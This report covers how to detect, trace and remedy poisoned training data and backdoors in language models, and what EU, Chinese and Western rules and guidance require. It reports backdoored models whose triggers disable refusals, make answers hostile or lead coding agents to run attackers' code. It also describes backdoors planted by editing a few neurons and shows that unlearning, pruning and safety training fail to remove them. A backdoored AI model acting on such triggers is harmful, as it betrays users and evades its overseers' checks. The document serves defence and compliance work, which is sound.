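In a post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report a search that also measured how far each string disconnected the model's refusals from the weights that normally produce them. It recovered 42% of the triggers. No method reliably found every backdoor, although many of the models were visibly odd in other ways, and some shifted by up to ten percentage points on a test of truthfulness. Measuring that shift requires a matching model trained on clean data. The defender in ToxScreen doesn't have one, but a company that trains its own models could make one.

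The two teams seem to disagree about whether a defender must know what a backdoor does in order to find it. The ToxScreen post argues that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without this knowledge, because every model has countless harmless conditional behaviours, such as replying in Spanish when a prompt begins by asking for it, and a search for all of them would produce endless false positives. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their scanner as needing no knowledge of the behaviour, but they measured success and weighted the three parts of the score differently for fixed replies and insecure code. In practice, then, their user also needs some idea of what to look for, which flagged examples supply.

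### Backdoors that did not come from the data

A backdoor in a model doesn't prove that its training data was poisoned. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could plant one by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model. The attacker needs access to the stored weights but doesn't need to do any training (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Microsoft hasn't seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

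An investigator should therefore compare the model's hash with the one recorded when training ended. If they differ, someone changed the weights afterwards, and the investigator should examine the storage system. For a downloaded model, the investigator can compare its weights with those of its supposed base model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while Microsoft's edits make large changes in a few places. Advanced AI agents could spot such edits when asked to look for them, but Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, as saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

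### Tracing bad behaviour back to the data

Some investigations start with a bad output instead of flagged data. For example, a customer might complain that a company's chatbot told them to turn off two-factor authentication. The company first checks whether the advice came from a web search or from the chatbot's instructions. If it came from the model's weights, the company then looks for the training examples that caused it.

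*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents an early method that groups training examples by their effect on the model's weights, then discards the groups that don't contribute to the attack until only the responsible examples remain. Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the examples it identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. This is much harder to do for LLMs, because they train on far more data and an answer can draw on many documents at once.

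The simplest way to investigate a bad answer from an LLM is to search the training data for the answer's words. *OLMoTrace* (2025) does this within seconds for trillions of tokens, but finds only passages that match word for word. Investigators can also search for text that a backdoored model recites in the first step of Microsoft's scan. On average, 42% to 95% of these texts contained the trigger, depending on the type of model.

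Influence functions can find examples that share no wording with the answer. They estimate how the model's output would change if the company removed one example $z$ and trained again:

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here $f$ measures how likely the bad answer is, $n$ is the number of training examples, $\nabla L(z)$ is the direction in which $z$ changes the weights during training, and $\nabla f$ is the direction that most affects the answer. $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the final weights, and adjusts for some weights being easier to shift than others. A large negative result means the answer would become less likely without $z$. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied an approximate version to models with up to 52 billion weights.

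This estimate covers one example at a time, so it can understate the effect of documents that create a backdoor together. If the data contains 500 poisoned documents and 250 are enough to create the backdoor, removing any single one would hardly matter. An investigator should therefore add up the influence of all the examples from each source or account. A high score identifies a cause but not a motive, so the investigator still has to look for innocent explanations.

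### Choosing a remedy

The available remedies differ in whether they help with a model that people are already using:

| Remedy | Effect on the current model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the flagged examples | None | The examples that the detector missed may be enough |
| Drop the whole source | None | Loses good data, and the attacker may use other sources |
| Retrain without the suspect data | Replaces it | Expensive, and the backdoor returns if enough poison remains |
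| Roll back to an earlier version | Replaces it quickly | Works only if that version predates the poison |
| Restrict what the model can do | Limits the damage at once | The backdoor is still there |

Deleting flagged examples takes little effort but may not be enough. In one of the *TraceGuard* tests described earlier, the backdoor survived even though the filter had caught most of the poison. If investigators conclude that poisoning is probable, the company should therefore consider removing everything from the same account or source, not just the flagged examples.

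Because retraining is expensive, researchers have tried to make models forget particular examples. This approach, called machine unlearning, has worked poorly against poisoning. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several practical methods on image classifiers and LLMs. None removed the effects of the poison, even with a fairly large computing budget. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied cases in which the developer has found only part of the bad data. They report that most methods work only if the developer has identified most of it. The same was true of retraining from scratch without the known bad examples, so incomplete identification is a problem even when the known examples are removed exactly.

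Further training on clean data is no more dependable. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and one kind made them harder to detect. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found that additional training on clean tasks made backdoored coding agents useful again but left the backdoors in place. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, and the trigger still worked on their largest model about 92% of the time after later training on entirely clean data.

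Hughes and colleagues also tried pruning, which deletes parts of the model in the hope that the backdoor occupies only a few of them. Removing half of the model's attention components cut the success rate of backdoors that disabled refusals from about 21% to 10%, but the model kept only about three quarters of its score on a general knowledge test. Removing 90% of the model raised the success rate of backdoors that made answers hostile in tone from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the general knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

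Repair sometimes works. It worked for Lukas and Kerschbaum's image classifiers, and it mostly worked for the brand preference in Graf and colleagues' study. A company can try a repair as long as it tests the result with the suspected trigger. It should also test fragments of the trigger, because backdoors often respond to them. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, one of the trigger's five tokens alone set off the backdoor about half the time.

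Restricting use is the one remedy that doesn't depend on finding the poison. It matters most for AI agents that can run commands, since *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a poisoned dataset can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolation, limiting their network access, and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions. Syros and colleagues say a company should also test an agent inside the software that will run it, because a backdoor may appear only there.

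A reasonable policy would start with steps that are easy to reverse. For an unexplained anomaly, the company can quarantine the examples, keeping them but leaving them out of training, and limit what the model is allowed to do. Probable poisoning justifies dropping the source from the next training run and going back to an earlier model if a suitable one exists. Once poisoning is established, the company should normally replace the model, check everything else that came from the same source, and warn others who received the data. The law may also require corrective action. The response should also depend on the possible harm. An unexplained anomaly may justify suspending an agent that controls a company's servers, but it is unlikely to justify suspending a program that sorts film reviews.

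### The cost of removing too much

A company that deletes 0.61% of a huge web dataset loses little overall, but the loss may fall almost entirely on a few groups. If 1% of the documents are in Latvian, a detector that flags 0.61% of the dataset could be flagging 61% of the Latvian documents and nothing else. Deleting them would make the model much worse at Latvian, even though the overall false-positive rate would look excellent.

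Past filters have removed some groups' writing far more often than others'. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined a widely used web dataset whose makers had removed every page containing a word on a banned list. The filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. It targeted offensive content, but poison detectors that treat rare text as suspicious have the same weakness. The detector of AI-written text described earlier also wrongly flagged far more bilingual pages than English-only ones.

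Wrongly removing data also hurts people. A contributor may lose work or their reputation because of a flagged pattern that came from a template. And if a company drops every source in which it finds poison, anyone could keep a newspaper or a minority-language forum out of its models by planting crude poison there.

Before deleting anything, a company should calculate the share of each language, dialect and source that it would lose. Exempting small languages from the scan would protect them from deletion, but attackers could then write in those languages. It is safer to scan them and have fluent speakers read what the detector flags. If the detector flags 6,100 of 10,000 Latvian documents, one person spending a minute on each could finish in about two and a half weeks.

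## What EU law requires when poisoning is possible or suspected

EU law regulates the data behind some AI systems, so a company will not always be free to decide how it handles a flag. The main law is the AI Act of 2024. Another regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it with effect from 27 July 2026.

The Act's strictest data rules cover high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for purposes such as recruitment or credit scoring, and others because they are safety components of regulated products such as machinery. A program that ranks job applications would be high-risk, but a customer-support chatbot normally would not.

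The high-risk rules will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026). The amendment postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Under the 2024 text, a system already on the market when the rules start generally falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. Providers therefore have about a year before they must meet these duties, and some older systems may never have to.

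### Article 10 and the quality of data

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their training, validation and testing data. Their practices must cover how they collected, labelled and cleaned the data, where it came from, and whether it contains biases that could endanger people or lead to illegal discrimination. Providers must also take measures against any such biases, but the article does not mention poisoning.

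Several of its requirements are still relevant to poisoned data. The requirement to know the origin of data means that a provider needs at least a basic provenance record. The rules on bias matter when poisoned data makes a system discriminate. Suppose someone gives low ratings to job applications in the training data that mention a women's football league, and a program learns to rank such applicants last. The provider has to look for this kind of bias whether or not anyone caused it deliberately. But if the poisoned data makes the program favour anyone who writes a secret phrase, the rules on bias may not help, because the phrase is unrelated to sex, ethnicity or any other protected characteristic.

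Article 10 also requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The qualifier probably means that one poisoned example doesn't put a provider in breach. On this interpretation, compliance would depend on whether the provider made a serious effort to find errors, given the system's purpose and the methods available. The summary on the Commission's page could mislead readers because it omits the qualifier and describes datasets as simply "free of errors", although the summaries aren't legally binding, according to a note.

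It is also unclear whether all poison counts as an error. A dog labelled "cat" plainly does, but the 90 answers that led a model to adopt Hitler's persona were all true, as were the labels in clean-label attacks. Article 10 separately requires "appropriate statistical properties", which might cover a dataset whose individual examples are fine but whose overall pattern is not. Both questions remain open until a court or regulator decides them.

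The requirement for representative data limits how much a provider can delete. A filter that removed most of the Latvian text from the training data for a system meant for use in Latvia could put the provider in breach of that requirement.

### Article 15(5) and measures against poisoning

Article 15(5) explicitly mentions data poisoning. Its 2024 wording, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires a high-risk system's technical solutions to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks on the training data. The requirement also covers attacks on pre-trained components, such as a downloaded model that already contains a backdoor.

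"Where appropriate" probably means that a provider needs a reason to leave a measure out, because the same sentence uses the mandatory words "shall include". A provider might still argue that the phrase makes every measure optional. Access controls and hash checks might be enough for a system that learns only from the provider's own sensor readings, kept in locked storage. Having no detection at all would be much harder to justify for a system that learns from web pages or paid raters.

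The qualifiers in the two articles do different work:

| Wording | Article | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| "appropriate for the intended purpose" | 10(2) | The thoroughness of data management depends on what the system is for |
| "to the best extent possible" | 10(3) | The provider must try to remove errors but need not achieve perfection |
| "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" | 15(5) | Security must be stronger where outsiders can write to the data or an attack could do great harm |
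| "where appropriate" | 15(5) | The provider may omit a measure that doesn't suit the system, but should be able to explain why |

None of these qualifiers makes the duty empty. A provider who never considered poisoning could not claim to have judged a scan inappropriate.

Article 15(5) first addresses attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system. That phrase clearly covers hackers, but it may not cover insiders. A contractor's rater has permission to submit ratings, though not to sabotage them, and an employee is hardly a third party. The later sentence about data poisoning doesn't specify who the attacker must be, so it is safer to assume that it covers insiders too.

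If there was no attacker, Article 15(4) may apply instead. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. A high-risk system with an accidental backdoor, like the one Huang and colleagues traced to birthday-cake pictures, could therefore be a compliance problem.

Neither article sets a maximum miss rate for a detector. Article 15 requires providers to declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but these describe the finished system. A program that ranks applications can be 95% accurate even if its provider's scan missed half the poisoned data. On how to measure accuracy and robustness, the article only tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods.

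### A flag before release

Suppose a provider trains the recruitment program on 52,000 rated applications. A detector flags 60 applications that mention the football league and have low ratings, and 57 of those ratings came from one rater's account. The Act has no rule about detector flags, so what the provider must do next is partly a matter of interpretation. The most relevant duties are in Articles 11, 17, 20, 72 and 73, described here from the 2024 text.

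Article 17 requires a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for complying with the Act. These must cover data management, including how the provider collects, labels, stores and filters data. If the provider uses a poison detector, the procedures should probably specify who reviews the data it flags and what they do next. The procedures can be proportionate to the provider's size, so a small company might need only a short document and one responsible person.

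A flag alone is not a failure to comply. The October 2025 draft of CEN-CENELEC's quality management standard, *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), defines a nonconformity as the non-fulfilment of a requirement. If the provider's procedure requires someone to review flags and nobody reviews these 60, that could be a nonconformity even if the ratings turn out to be honest. If someone reviews them promptly and finds an innocent cause, there would be nothing to correct.

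Article 11 requires technical documentation before release. The contents listed in Annex IV include where the training data came from, how people labelled it, and how the provider cleaned it, with outlier detection as an example. They also include the cybersecurity measures and signed, dated test reports. A poison scan is arguably both a cleaning method and a security measure, so the provider should describe the scan and its results, though Annex IV doesn't require a list of every flag. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after release, and the authorities can ask to see it.

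If the anomaly remains unexplained after the investigation, the provider can still release the program as long as it meets the Act's requirements. Here, the provider would have to test whether applicants who mention the league rank lower than otherwise identical ones. If they do, it should not release the program until it has fixed the problem, whether the rater was malicious or prejudiced.

### The same flag after release

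Now suppose the provider released the program a year ago and finds the 60 applications while preparing a new version. Under Article 72, it must collect and analyse data on the program's performance for as long as the program is in use, to check that the program still complies. A flag in old training data gives the provider something specific to look for, even though it isn't performance data in the ordinary sense, and the provider would find it hard to defend leaving it out of its monitoring.

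Article 20 applies when a provider considers, or has reason to consider, that a released high-risk system doesn't comply with the Act. The provider must then immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers (the organisations that use the system). The words "has reason to consider" mean a provider can't escape the duty by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion, though they probably don't cover every suspicion.

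In the earlier example of a small dataset, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of clean examples produced about 2,650 flags among 52,000 examples, 50 of them correct. A completely clean dataset of that size would produce about 2,600, give or take 50. The total is therefore no reason to consider a system non-compliant, but a repeatable test showing that the program marks down women who mention their football league is a very good reason.

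The legal trigger is non-compliance, which doesn't always correspond to the grade of evidence for poisoning. If the program demonstrably discriminates, immediate action can be required even if the anomaly is unexplained. Established poisoning may require no action, for instance if a provider finds a page from Poison Fountain in its data and tests show no effect on the model. A successful insertion doesn't seem to prove a breach of Article 15(5) by itself, because the article requires measures to respond to attacks and resolve them as well as prevent them.

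If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 20 requires the provider, once aware of that risk, to immediately investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products. These duties can apply well before anyone suffers the kind of harm that makes an event a serious incident.

To satisfy Article 20, the provider would have to replace or restrict the released model, and probably also close or supervise the rater's account. The draft quality management standard defines corrective action as removing the cause of a nonconformity and preventing it from happening again. Deleting the 60 applications from the dataset would not be enough, because the released model would stay the same.

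Retraining can require a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The Act requires one after a substantial modification, which includes any unplanned change that affects compliance. If the original assessment already describes how the provider would retrain without a suspect source and test the result, the change is easier to treat as planned.

### Why a flag is seldom a serious incident

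Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

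A flag in a dataset is not a serious incident, because it has not led to any of these outcomes. Before release, it normally can't lead to one, because nobody has used the system. Even confirmed poisoning isn't a serious incident if the provider removes the poison before it leads to one of these outcomes. A serious incident also doesn't require poisoning. If the recruitment program rejected women in breach of EU equality law, the provider might have to report it even if the cause was an honest mistake in the ratings.

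The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must usually do so within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, but within ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Because these periods run from awareness of the incident, a provider who found the flag in March and learned in June that the program had rejected women would count from June, though the authorities would surely ask what it had done since March.

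An investigation into poisoning can easily take longer than 15 days, since it may involve training several models. The provider can report before the investigation ends, because Article 73 allows an incomplete first report. It also doesn't need to know who planted the examples or why, because the duty to report depends on the link between the system and the harm.

Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This seems to conflict with Article 20's duty to act immediately. But the restriction concerns investigations, so it shouldn't force a provider to leave a dangerous system running. The sensible solution is to save the model, data and logs first, then disable the system or restore an older version.

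The table gives a plausible reading of how these duties apply. The Act itself does not mention flags or grades of evidence for poisoning.

| What the provider knows | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| A detector flagged some examples | Follow the review procedure and document the scan | Follow the review procedure; normally no corrective action or report |
| Unexplained anomaly, with no effect found | Record it and test the system for related behaviour | Add the behaviour to the monitoring |
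| Probable poisoning, with a harmful effect | Fix the system before release | Take corrective action, tell deployers, and inform the authority if there is a risk |
| Established poisoning, with no effect found | Remove the source and close the route the attacker used | The same, and check whether the security measures were adequate |
| The system has probably caused one of the listed harms | Not applicable | Report a serious incident, whatever the cause |

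### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as LLMs, and their providers. These have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Unlike the high-risk duties, the rules are already relevant to a developer that finds poisoned data.

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their training data. Under Annex XI, this includes the data's origin, how the provider filtered it, and any measures to detect unsuitable sources. A website known to publish poisoned data would be an unsuitable source on any reasonable reading, but the Act doesn't set a standard for detecting such sources. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty unless the model poses a systemic risk.

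Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Providers must test these models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Article 55 doesn't mention training data, but recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives securing datasets as one way to provide that protection.

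The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Its safety and security chapter includes checking training data for signs of tampering among the measures against insider threats. This measure fits an employee who slips examples into a training run better than a stranger who posts poisoned data on a public website, where the developer's crawler collects it. The Code's more general commitment to assess and reduce systemic risks might cover the second case if the poisoned data could cause large-scale harm.

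The Code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. An intruder rewriting a developer's stored training data might count as such a breach even before any model had trained on the data, but a detector flagging a web page would not.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission presents it as a practical way to comply, but European Parliament Research points out that only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked anyone to write such standards for general-purpose models.

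A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually doesn't take on these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning a large model on 52,000 support answers would use far less. But if the company builds a high-risk system on the model, Articles 10 and 15 will apply to that system.

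### When someone has altered personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may set the tightest deadline, although it doesn't mention data poisoning. It has applied since 2018 and covers both high-risk systems and low-risk ones, such as the customer-support chatbot.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires organisations to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk, and it mentions the integrity of systems and regular testing of the measures. Training data often contains personal data, as the company's past support chats do. Hashes, access limits and a change log are natural ways to protect the chats' integrity, although the GDPR doesn't prescribe them.

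A personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access. Whether poisoning is a breach therefore depends on how the attacker did it:

| Event | Personal data breach? |
|---|---|
| An intruder edits customers' stored chats | Yes |
| An intruder adds invented chats without changing real ones | Probably, if the intruder could read the real ones |
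| A contractor delivers poisoned answers about no real person | Normally no |
| The company's crawler collects a poisoned public web page | Normally no, since nobody broke the company's security |

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, an organisation must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must record the breach, its effects and the action taken in response, even if it doesn't have to notify the authority. A contractor that processes the data on the organisation's behalf must tell the organisation about a breach without undue delay.

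The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, considers an organisation aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, and allows a short investigation first. A detector's flag on an odd-looking chat would hardly create such certainty, since customers write many odd messages. A hash mismatch on a locked export is stronger evidence. The company should then quickly compare the two versions and check the access log. The 72 hours, which include weekends, begin once it finds that somebody has edited customers' chats.

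The company may have to notify the authority before it knows whether the edits were meant to poison a model. The alteration is a breach whatever the motive, though the motive can affect the risk to customers. The intruder's access to their addresses and complaints might do them a lot of harm even if training on the edited chats does none. If the risk to them is high, Article 34 requires the company to tell them too.

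In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the Article 33 notification deadline to 96 hours and limiting notification to high-risk breaches. Organisations should therefore check which version of the article is in force when they write their procedures.

### The draft standard on cybersecurity

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing standards that should make the Act's general wording more concrete. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. This presumption applies only after the European Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

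The standard for Article 15(5) has the draft number prEN 18282. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), dates from May 2026 and deals with poisoning in several places:

- **Clause 10.1** is about measures against data poisoning. Its five parts (prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control) follow the list in Article 15(5).
- **Clause 11.4** is about testing a system's resistance to poisoning.
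- **Clause 11.9** contains the acceptance criteria for tests.
- **Clause 12** is about documentation, including a record of threats, risks, technical measures and test results.

The draft promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. How strict these are will matter a great deal to providers, but they can't take up much room, because clause 11.4 shares a page with three other headings and clause 11.9 shares one with four. The contents list has a heading for assumptions about what the attacker knows under the tests with deceptive inputs to a finished system, but not under poisoning. An attacker who knows the poisoning detector can make an excellent test result worthless.

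Two of the draft's principles give providers some freedom. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, providers can use another measure if they justify it in the technical documentation. The draft also accepts that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and it doesn't guarantee protection against every attack. This fits the evidence that no detector finds every kind of poison. The written justification is very important, because providers could use the exception to do nothing if a weak one were enough.

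Some of the draft's definitions are broader than the Act's wording. Its definition of "data poisoning attack" includes poisoning the data that a system looks up during use. This would cover the invented hot-dog-eating championship that chatbots repeated from a website, even though it needn't have been in any training data. A provider who follows the draft should record which kind of poisoning it means.

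The draft also uses "incident" for events that have the *potential* to compromise a system or its assets. Probable poisoning in a training set could easily be an incident in this sense without being a serious incident under Article 73. A company that uses one word for both could report too much or fail to make a report that the law requires.

It is unclear whether prEN 18282 sets a numerical error rate. The free sample contains none, but it ends at page 13, and the acceptance criteria are on page 39. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, lists the full text at €149.80 or more.

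### The draft on datasets, and the delays

Another draft, prEN 18284, on dataset quality and governance, is meant to support Article 10. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*, it defines metrics and methods for assessing whether data is representative, relevant, complete and correct. The published scope mentions neither poisoning nor a numerical error rate.

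An outline from June 2025 does include poisoning. Davenport (2025), the working group's convenor, presented it in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. It has separate sections on poisoned data and poisoned annotations, so it distinguishes tampered content from dishonest labels. Both sections refer to the cybersecurity standard, and the outline gives no error rate either.

An unexplained anomaly could fall into a gap between the two drafts. The dataset outline leaves poisoning to cybersecurity, while prEN 18282 concentrates on malicious third parties and doesn't replace the rules on data governance. Until it is known whether there was an attacker, the anomaly might belong under either draft. A provider would do well to put one person in charge of such cases, so that the data team and the security team don't each assume the other is handling them.

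Neither standard is finished. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announces exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

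So far, only the quality management standard has been published and gained legal effect. The Commission announced the standard's reference in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed prEN 18282 and prEN 18284 as under development. In October, European Parliament Research described all the remaining standards as under development.

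Germany's public comment period for prEN 18282 ended on 15 July 2026. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. If CEN and CENELEC meet that date, the Commission will have less than eleven months to review the standard before the first high-risk duties apply.

The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026, published on 27 November). Greater transparency could help a company find out how much poisoned data its detector is allowed to miss.

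Providers can use other guidance in the meantime. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a cybersecurity guide with a section on data security. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* describes ETSI EN 304 223, a finished European standard that covers data poisoning among other threats. Neither the guide nor the standard creates a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. A provider that follows them, or the draft of prEN 18282, would still have to show, with its own evidence, that its measures against poisoning suit its data and the harm its system could do.

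## What rules and guidance outside the EU ask for

Two Chinese national standards specify how many training examples to check and how many may fail, whereas EU law sets no such numbers. However, the Chinese numbers apply to illegal and harmful content, and the clause on poisoned data is a recommendation with no numbers. Guidance from Western governments and standards bodies addresses poisoning more directly, but it doesn't set error rates either.

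### China's quotas for training data

Two standards from the State Administration for Market Regulation took effect on 1 November 2025. The service standard, GB/T 45654, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. The data standard is GB/T 45652, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025).

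The T in GB/T marks a standard as recommended, so neither standard is compulsory by itself. But the service standard supports the registration of services that can shape public opinion, so a company that has to register such a service has good reason to follow it. In an introductory note to its English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

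The main quotas are as follows:

| Check | Amount to check | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before collecting from it | A random sample of no fixed size | At most 5% illegal or harmful content |
| Each source, after collecting from it | A random sample of no fixed size | At most 5%, or the provider may not train on it |
| Manual check of the training data | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% must pass |
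| Automated check of the training data | At least 10% of all items | At least 98% must pass |

A source can be a website's domain, a supplier or an open-source dataset. The service standard applies the last two checks separately to text, images, audio and video, but only in an annex that is for reference. The data standard includes them in the assessment itself and applies them to the training data as a whole.

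Content counts as illegal or harmful if it contains any of 29 listed risks, such as incitement to overthrow the state, ethnic discrimination, copyright infringement or invasion of privacy. Poisoning isn't on the list, but one listed risk, "false and harmful information", would cover some poison, such as fake medical advice. It would not cover a harmless-looking sentence that acts as a trigger.

Providers must filter all their data before training, so the two checks of the training data test how well the filter worked, and they do this reasonably well. If 5% of a dataset were illegal, a manual sample of 4,000 items would contain about 200 illegal ones, and the dataset would pass only about 0.2% of the time, assuming the reviewers recognised every illegal item.

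These checks would probably miss a rare, targeted poison. In the earlier example of 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, the manual sample has only a 0.4% chance of including one. The automated sample of 26 million documents would contain about 25 poisoned ones, but it passes with up to 520,000 failures, so the dataset could pass even if the software caught all 25. The software probably wouldn't catch them, because its keywords and classifiers are designed to detect the listed risks.

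The same problem arises in small datasets. If 50 of the contractor's 52,000 support answers were poisoned, a sample of 4,000 would contain about four of them, and the file could pass with up to 160 failures. A reviewer who recognised one of the four should investigate, but the quota alone wouldn't require it.

### China's clauses on poison and backdoors

The data standard recommends that providers detect poisoned data and then repair or filter it. It gives two examples of poisoning. An attacker might add many mislabelled or irrelevant samples to make the model worse overall, or add samples with a particular feature so that the model gives wrong outputs for particular inputs. The second description fits most backdoors.

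An assessor checks the system logs for evidence that the provider found and dealt with poisoned data. However, this check is one of four optional items in the general assessment, so a provider can pass without looking for poisoned data.

Some of the compulsory items may do more to expose it:

- **Sources:** Providers must record the web address of data from websites, and the dataset name and organisation for data from suppliers. They must also keep training batches separate and label them, so that they can trace the data later.
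- **Specialist fine-tuning data:** In a field such as medicine, providers must look for false, misleading, invented or tampered content and deal with it. The assessor checks the results in a sample of the records. A medical chatbot's provider may therefore have to look for tampering that the provider of a general chatbot could ignore.
- **Data from other AI models:** Providers must record which service generated the data, its version and when they obtained the data. This would help an investigator who suspects that a student model has picked up a hidden preference from its teacher. But the teacher's base model and its instructions, which matter just as much, aren't on the list.

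The data standard also requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, such as text in one language. Taken literally, this would allow at most 100 sources per type and exclude almost every individual website. The assessment method mentions the 1% only for open-source datasets, so the rule may apply just to them. Either way, it does little to protect against a few hundred bad pages inside a large source such as Common Crawl.

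The service standard adds two safeguards for labelled data. The person who reviews a label can't be the person who wrote it, and a reviewer must approve every item that teaches the model safe behaviour. A dishonest rater would therefore need to deceive a colleague, though a bad choice between two ordinary answers may not look dishonest.

Providers must also inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal promptly with any they find. According to the annex, an assessor checks whether the provider has a technical plan for detection and records showing it was carried out. The standard doesn't specify how many backdoors an inspection should be able to find, so a provider could follow its plan with a scanner that finds almost none.

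The standard gives fine-tuning and machine unlearning as examples of how to deal with a backdoor, though both often failed in the experiments described earlier.

China may also require some AI services to prevent data poisoning. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) describes draft measures for AI services that interact in a human-like way. The draft would require providers to clean and label their training data and prevent poisoning and tampering.

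### Joint guidance from six security agencies

*AI Data Security* (2025) is the most detailed Western text on poisoned data. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, and it is not binding. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

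Much of the advice concerns provenance. An organisation should log changes to its data in a signed ledger that allows new entries but no alterations to old ones. It should hash the data to detect changes made during storage or transit, and whoever revises the data should sign the new version.

The agencies also say that an organisation should verify the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, it should abort the training and audit the whole database. This is sensible because a locked database shouldn't fail the check without a reason. The agencies don't say when an anomaly detector's flags, which are much weaker evidence, should stop training.

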